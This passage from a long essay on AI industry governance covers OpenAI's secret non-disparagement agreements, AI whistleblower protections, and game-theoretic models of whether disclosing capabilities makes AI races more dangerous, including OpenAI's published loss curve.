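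The memo adds to Amodei's public reasons more than it contradicts them. In it, he does most of what Walzer looks for in a politician. He names the wrong, or something close to it, and doesn't pretend that the good result cancels it. But he confessed to employees, many of whom owned shares that stood to gain from the investment, and the public learned of his regret only because somebody leaked the memo. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

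### How far to trust private papers

People aren't necessarily more honest in private papers than in public ones. Altman sent his May 2015 email to a very rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted. He may have believed every word, but he also had a reason to present the project as a way to beat Google. Anthropic's pitch has the same weakness. Brockman's notes are better evidence because he was writing for himself, though people also use private notes to try out thoughts they later reject.

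Litigants choose which passages to show. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the call notes that OpenAI published in response, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into something that is essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The words the filing omitted change the meaning. OpenAI has also blacked out what Brockman wrote directly below his plan for a for-profit and a government project, and its extract from his November notes has a gap in the middle. Copies of the same email can also differ in wording. In the compilation, Brockman and Sutskever write that they were about to make a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's copy has "(even the non-solicit agreement)".

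The subject of a lawsuit also limits what becomes public. Musk sued over the nonprofit, so the public now knows a lot about who wanted which shares in 2017 but very little about how OpenAI decided any particular model was safe enough to release. An official inquiry can ask for anything relevant to a decision, as the inquiry that published Tony Blair's private notes on Iraq did. Leaks depend on employees willing to take a risk, and for years OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

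A draft may differ from the final decision. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit arm. It said OpenAI had considered becoming a for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". The version OpenAI published five days later left this out and said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. OpenAI may have cut the sentence because it was too revealing or inaccurate, or just to save space.

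Leaders who expect a lawsuit may also write less down. Altman was already careful in December 2018, when he told Musk that he was happy to discuss fundraising and hardware but "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He may have been as worried about hackers or competitors as about courts. The trial has given every executive another reason for caution. Brockman had asked himself in writing whether a statement would be a lie, and his opponent's lawyers built much of their case on the answer. Executives who never write such questions down have less to fear from a court, but they may also find it easier to avoid asking themselves those questions.

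## May a company restrict what its own staff say about it?

If executives put less in writing, outsiders have to rely more on the people who were in the room. For years, OpenAI used its exit paperwork to keep those people from criticising it after they left.

### Seven days to sign

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o and lost both leaders of its team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. One of them, Jan Leike, at first announced only "I resigned." That Friday the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, explained why former staff were saying so little. OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

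Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he wanted to stay free to say so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. By his own estimate, it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not disclose its confidential information.

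Piper's second article for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign the papers. When one of them asked for another week to review them, a company representative refused. Another person was told that not signing "could impact your equity". One man hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and said it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might not have been able to sell them for years.

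### What the leaders knew

Altman apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in the documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

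OpenAI executives had signed the leaked papers. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that held the staff's equity. Those documents gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or stop people from selling it.

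Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign long documents they haven't read. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) argues that the clause was too unusual for lawyers to add without asking anyone. It also points out that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February, yet Lightcap signed papers with similar terms as late as 29 April. A year later Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a filing in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

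Altman may not have known, but the signatures show that he had every opportunity to find out. Under Thompson's stricter standard for officials, not knowing would be a poor excuse.

### The release

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its exit papers and to free former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Mowshowitz thought that some key people had probably negotiated mutual terms. If so, the exception covered some of those who knew most.

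The message didn't mention tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this doesn't rule out barring them from selling because of what they say.

Outsiders also couldn't tell who was free to speak, since people still under the agreement couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, invited former employees to declare publicly that they were no longer bound. Readers could then suspect that a former employee who hadn't made this declaration was still under the agreement.

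Anthropic had used a milder version. One of its founders acknowledged that summer that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms, would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the terms. A critic replied that the agreements he had seen clearly required secrecy.

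### What silence is worth

Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company. Each has a one in ten chance of finding something bad enough to criticise in public if the company is careful, and a one in two chance if it is careless. If they are free to speak and decide independently, the chance that all ten stay quiet is about 35 per cent at the careful company and 0.1 per cent at the careless one, so their silence is strong evidence that the company is careful. If all ten have promised never to criticise it, they will be silent in both cases, and their silence is not evidence either way. If the promise is also secret, the public will still be reassured by their silence.

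This is why the ban on mentioning the agreement was worse than an open ban on criticism. Second-order publicity requires that the public be able to debate a rule of secrecy, but OpenAI hid the rule as well as what it concealed. The policy also fails Kant's test. A company can't usefully announce that former staff must choose between their savings and their right to criticise it, because nobody would then mistake their silence for approval. OpenAI abandoned the policy within a week of Piper's first article.

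Staff are often the only people who can check a company's claim to be more careful than its rivals. In July 2024, for example, the *Washington Post* quoted several OpenAI employees who said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet the launch date, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Chuck Grassley (2024). Under the old exit terms, a researcher who resigned over that launch and said why could have lost everything they had earned.

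The best defence of such agreements is that nobody has to sign one. Companies often pay departing staff for their discretion, and a bitter former employee can do a lot of damage. A lawyer who drafts such agreements told Mowshowitz that much of what OpenAI did was standard practice, though not the seven-day deadline. But in return for signing, OpenAI offered people only what they already owned. Even an employee who is paid fairly for signing can't sign away the public's interest in hearing the criticism. If a former employee tells damaging lies, the company can sue for defamation.

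### Secrets that staff should keep

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it by name. Six people signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
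2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The first three do not expose a company's legitimate secrets, because staff can say that testing was rushed without describing a training method or the company's defences.

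The fourth is harder to accept because an alarmed employee might be wrong about the danger, or might publish a weakness that attackers could exploit, and the same employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed. But some confidential facts bear directly on whether a company is being reckless, and if staff can't show them to anyone outside, the company is left to judge its own conduct.

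Confidentiality also weakened the signatories' own case. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that anyone hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers couldn't tell whether the group knew of worse things it couldn't mention or had little more to tell.

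### Whom the law protects

OpenAI whistleblowers had also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements (Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024)). According to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards, and wanted a fine for each improper agreement. Grassley asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

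Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. As the Right to Warn signatories pointed out, that is little help when the danger they fear is legal. California closed part of this gap with SB 53. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to silence a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no illegal act. The developer also may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports such a danger.

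Under California's SB 53, an employee can report a danger only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. These provisions don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees can report violations of the law, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger that breaks no rule. It isn't clear exactly who belongs to this group, and an engineer who trains models and sees the testing schedule shrink might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

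Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. Officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter, except those that accuse them (Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). This should make it harder for a board to claim that it was not told about a concern.

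Federal protection designed for AI workers is still a proposal. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover current and former staff who take concerns to the federal government, including Congress, and 22 groups wrote in support of it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it and was still there in June 2026. In August Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

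The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that Act. Unlike California's law, the directive can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But it mainly covers breaches of law, and racing as such doesn't breach the AI Act.

Even under a good law, employees still have to prove why they lost their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him in 2024 after he took a memo about its poor security to the board. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the case, gives his account and warns that it is only his side. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. It said it fired her for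 sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to the remaining employees.

### Speaking out in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that had more than 115 million views by the next day. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

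Coxon told Curi and Caputo that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. A public defence of racing needs this kind of testimony because it concerns whether people inside the company exaggerate the threat from rivals. It is one man's impression after four months there, but colleagues who disagree can now say so.

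Two people who still worked at Anthropic partly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote a post saying Coxon was right about the danger and giving his own estimate of the extinction risk. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

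Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and called this "the big issue". Two months earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed the open letter on pacing AI development.

Staff can say much more than they could in early 2024. Coxon criticised OpenAI while he still held equity in it, which risked punishment under the old exit papers. He gave up his Anthropic equity because he left two months before it vested, not because he spoke.

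What Hubinger and Marks said is weaker evidence that staff are free to dissent, because Amodei, the chief executive, had already said much the same about the danger. Signing the July letter was also fairly safe at Anthropic, since he signed it too. Stronger evidence would be an employee who kept their job after saying that the closest rival was further behind than the company's leaders claimed, or after naming a safety test the company had skipped to save time.

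None of the statements that Nolan and Axios reported included an internal risk estimate or a testing schedule. The public learned what several insiders believe, but got few of the facts it would need to check those beliefs. Confidentiality agreements and ordinary caution may each explain part of this. Employees may also stay quiet for financial reasons, even without an agreement. In September Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and an employee who owns shares stands to lose money by revealing anything that would frighten investors.

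A listing would also remove one of the threats that OpenAI used in 2024, which was exclusion from tender offers. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange and any initial restrictions on selling have expired, former employees can sell their shares without being invited to a tender offer.

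## Would candour about racing make the race worse?

Employees who speak out mostly leave out internal risk estimates and testing schedules, and a leader who argues from necessity has a serious reason to do the same. If a company reveals how close it is to a decisive system, or how much it thinks winning matters, its rivals may speed up. Candour would then increase the danger the company says it is racing to reduce, which would make the necessity argument self-defeating in Kant's sense.

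Companies don't always explain their silence by saying that disclosure would spur rivals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that when Google withheld figures on its computing power, it cited trade secrets and the risk that reverse engineering would expose security weaknesses. But the worry about spurring rivals is older than today's frontier models, and economists and political scientists have worked out when it is justified.

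The answer depends partly on what the leader discloses. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good. He also argued that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives, so that any developer who paused for safety would lose. A leader defending a race would also have to disclose how dangerous they think the race is.

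### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

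A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*).

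Armstrong and colleagues solve the other two cases in a similar way. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability, Δ is its lead over the second team, and *K* stands for *en* − *e* + 1. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if μ is below *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
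| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ is above *e* |

Take two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and let *e* be 1 and μ be 2. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions, and the stronger team wins by 0.5 to 0.2 with no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the weaker team knows it could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution. The stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.3 to avoid being overtaken, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 per cent.

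Now give the weaker team a capability of only 0.3. If the stronger team knows this, it can take full precautions and still win, so there is no risk. If it doesn't know, it again accepts a 25 per cent chance of disaster, out of fear of a competitor who isn't there. Open knowledge makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and the overall effect depends on how often each kind occurs. Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

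| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When rivals dislike each other less and skill counts for less, as in the second row, telling every team everything is safer than leaving each team to guess about the others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know, and they acknowledge this later in the paper. In the five-team race, what the teams know about one another hardly affects the danger, most of which comes from the number of competitors.

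The safest column, in which developers don't know their own capabilities, is also no longer realistic. In 2013, AI researchers plausibly had little idea of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now measure their systems constantly, so the choice is between the last two columns, where the model gives much less support to secrecy.

### When luck matters

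Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model of two competing states, the chance that the first state wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. If *m* is 20, the same lead gives it 88 per cent.

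They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, this happens once *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Two states that know they are nearly level have little reason to drop their precautions if luck will probably decide the winner, whereas a weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities still has reason to gamble.

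So the case against candour depends on both a bitter rivalry and a race in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Leaders who justify racing by necessity claim that a rival's victory would be terrible, which would make the rivalry bitter. But their argument doesn't establish that small leads are decisive. If the leading companies keep overtaking each other, as they have so far, small leads don't matter much.

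This could change near the end of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to build one, and the United States was hiding its results and spending heavily. On this account, capabilities are safest to disclose early. A leader who expects secrecy to become necessary therefore has reason to explain the company's position now, before a small lead can decide the race.

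Both models leave out a great deal. They assume that capabilities are fixed, that everybody believes what they learn, and that competitors choose their precautions once, without making agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own caution, and the danger grows regardless of what the two sides know. That version fits AI better, since a company in second place can also lose control of a model.

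### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In October 1957 he said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States hurried to catch up. By then the US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

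Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing the facts. American secrecy also contributed. President Eisenhower had spy-plane intelligence that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he didn't publish it, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Voters therefore chose partly on the basis of a race that the Soviet Union was losing.

But ignorance can't explain the whole build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. By then the programme had budgets and supporters of its own. Announcing the truth was also risky. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration revealed how far ahead the United States was, and some historians think the humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

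In other cases, a public display of capability set off a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led Eisenhower to prioritise a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence that it is true in general, but they do show that keeping quiet is very different from exaggerating. A developer who withholds its progress leaves its rivals guessing, while one who tells investors that nobody will be able to catch up makes the same mistake of exaggerating that Khrushchev did.

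Overestimating a rival can be just as harmful. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Announcing that one is racing

A leader can also reveal intentions without revealing capabilities. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk can encourage developers to cut corners and make it harder for governments and researchers to cooperate.

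The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* show roughly how this could happen. When everyone's capabilities are known, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, and 0.3 if enmity is 1. A speech that convinced both sides that losing would be twice as bad would therefore halve the winner's precautions, even if it revealed nothing about anyone's technology.

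The risk that candour could make the race worse is a good reason not to exaggerate the stakes, but a poor reason to hide a decision to race. Rivals already know that the leading companies and countries are competing. A company that says it would go more slowly without rivals gives them no technical help. If anything, they learn that an agreement might be possible.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a fixed maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer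 stable, and the leader holds back at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, so the result depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain in this model. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as the firms could develop AI, and both firms have agreed to match its pace. A firm that secretly develops at full speed gains half a month of progress on its rival every month. It gains only two weeks if the rival finds out after one month, but three months if its newest models stay hidden for six, which makes cheating much more tempting.

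In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, so information has the opposite effect from the one that worried Armstrong and colleagues. A firm might be tempted to speed up when it knows a rival is close, but it has a reason not to if it knows it will soon be caught. Amodei's calls for a coordinated slowdown make sense only if the world is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model than Armstrong's. A leader who wants such a slowdown can't easily argue that rivals must know nothing about the company's unreleased AI models.

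### Warnings, risk estimates and safety methods

A warning can reveal a capability indirectly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The warning gives a rival a reason to be careful, because the danger is real, and a reason to hurry, because the laboratory may be ahead. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be ahead. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often. A sensible rival therefore treats a voluntary warning as weaker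 evidence of a lead than the same finding in a compulsory report.

Ding finds that rewarding warnings can backfire. Over much of the model's range, doubling what a laboratory gains from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. But if the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk, because the laboratory wouldn't issue a warning that it expected to do more harm than good. Outside rewards such as praise and new customers can break this guarantee. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right about the motive, the guarantee wouldn't apply to that warning.

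These results assume that the rival could still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the lead would discourage it instead. Ding also points out that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has said that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So companies do react to news of progress, though in this case OpenAI acted on rumours rather than an announcement.

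Publishing an estimate of the overall risk reveals less to rivals than reporting a specific danger. If Anthropic estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and published the figure, its rivals would learn almost nothing about how far ahead it was, and any who believed the figure would have more reason to be careful. But a sudden jump in the estimate might suggest that the company had built something new. Publishing on a fixed schedule, with the reasons for any change, would leave less room for such guesses.

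Safety methods are the easiest thing to share, but sharing them doesn't guarantee a safer race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, making a technology safer can make competitors more willing to use it, which can cancel the benefits. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain can work only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow, so the leader would need some idea of the gap's size to know whether to offer it.

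### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures across the industry was more urgent.

The figures are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

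OpenAI had tested every model in the record on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted a trend to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. OpenAI has therefore given its rivals a rough way to estimate when it might reach the next threshold it considers important, which is what those who object to candour say a company shouldn't do.

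Rivals also learned that pretraining is producing gains again. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as long-awaited evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining hadn't plateaued. A competitor who had doubted this now has a reason to spend more on pretraining.

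But rivals may have known most of this already. gw (2026), a forum user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump fits what people in the field commonly understood. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and Greg Brockman had described a model finished around March as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the sudden improvement may be largely catching up and needn't continue at the same rate. Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

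The public had more to learn than OpenAI's rivals did. Rivals have their own loss curves and hire one another's researchers, while most citizens had no way to check whether AI progress was speeding up. Citizens can now ask OpenAI whether the recent pace will last and what it plans to do before reaching 0.70. They still don't know how dangerous OpenAI thinks reaching 0.70 would be, or how fast the company would go without competitors.

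The curve also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so a rival who saw only the curve could badly misjudge how capable OpenAI's finished products were. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best such models were improving overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

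Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures, though he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's worries is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of the later stages of training, which have their own alignment problems.

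OpenAI's candour therefore led at least one close competitor to be more candid. It may also have made other companies hurry. A decision to bring forward a training run would be secret and could take months to show up in a new model, so it is too early to tell.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

A company might disclose only part of what it knows, to get the benefits of disclosure without spurring its rivals. Governments face a similar problem when they negotiate over weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack, and that often no arrangement does both. They apply this argument to Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

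AI companies may have an easier time, because some measures of progress, such as loss, reveal little about how a company achieved it. But companies can manipulate a simple number. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, whose loss would be infinite however capable it was. Someone would have to inspect the model and its training to rule out subtler tricks, which brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem.

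Delayed disclosure works well for some secrets. A company can reveal a software flaw after defenders have fixed it, and the training loss of a 2023 model is of little use to a competitor now. But delay works badly for the current pace of development, because six months could hide a leading American company's entire lead over its closest rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would then find it much harder to trust each other, and the public would be debating risks that the company had already taken.

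Publishing a combined figure for several companies hides each one's own figure only if there are enough companies. If an evaluator publishes an average loss of 0.75 for two developers, the one with a loss of 0.78 can work out that the other's is 0.72. With five developers, each could calculate only the average of the other four, but the public couldn't tell which of the five was racing hardest.

Confidential reports to an evaluator or regulator keep more of the detail. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings sharply reduces the chance that each public warning makes a rival speed up. Officials could learn a lot from such reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets, but finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, especially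 those that companies use internally. With confidential reports, citizens would still have to rely on someone else's judgement of whether the race was necessary.

An evaluator who had seen several companies' figures could publish a conclusion, such as "the nearest rival is at least six months behind", without publishing the figures themselves. That would take away much of the excuse for racing, and in the two-team model it would let the leader take more precautions. But if the evaluator spoke up only when the gap was wide, everyone would take silence to mean that the race was close, and the companies might cut corners just as they would after seeing the figures. The evaluator could avoid this by reporting regularly on something other than the gap, such as whether each company had kept to the limits it had accepted.

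## Can boards, trusts and outside evaluators hold these leaders to account?

An outside evaluator can report on a race only if the company gives it access or is forced to. The boards and trusts that supervise AI leaders have a similar problem, since many of them depend on those leaders for information and sometimes for their seats.

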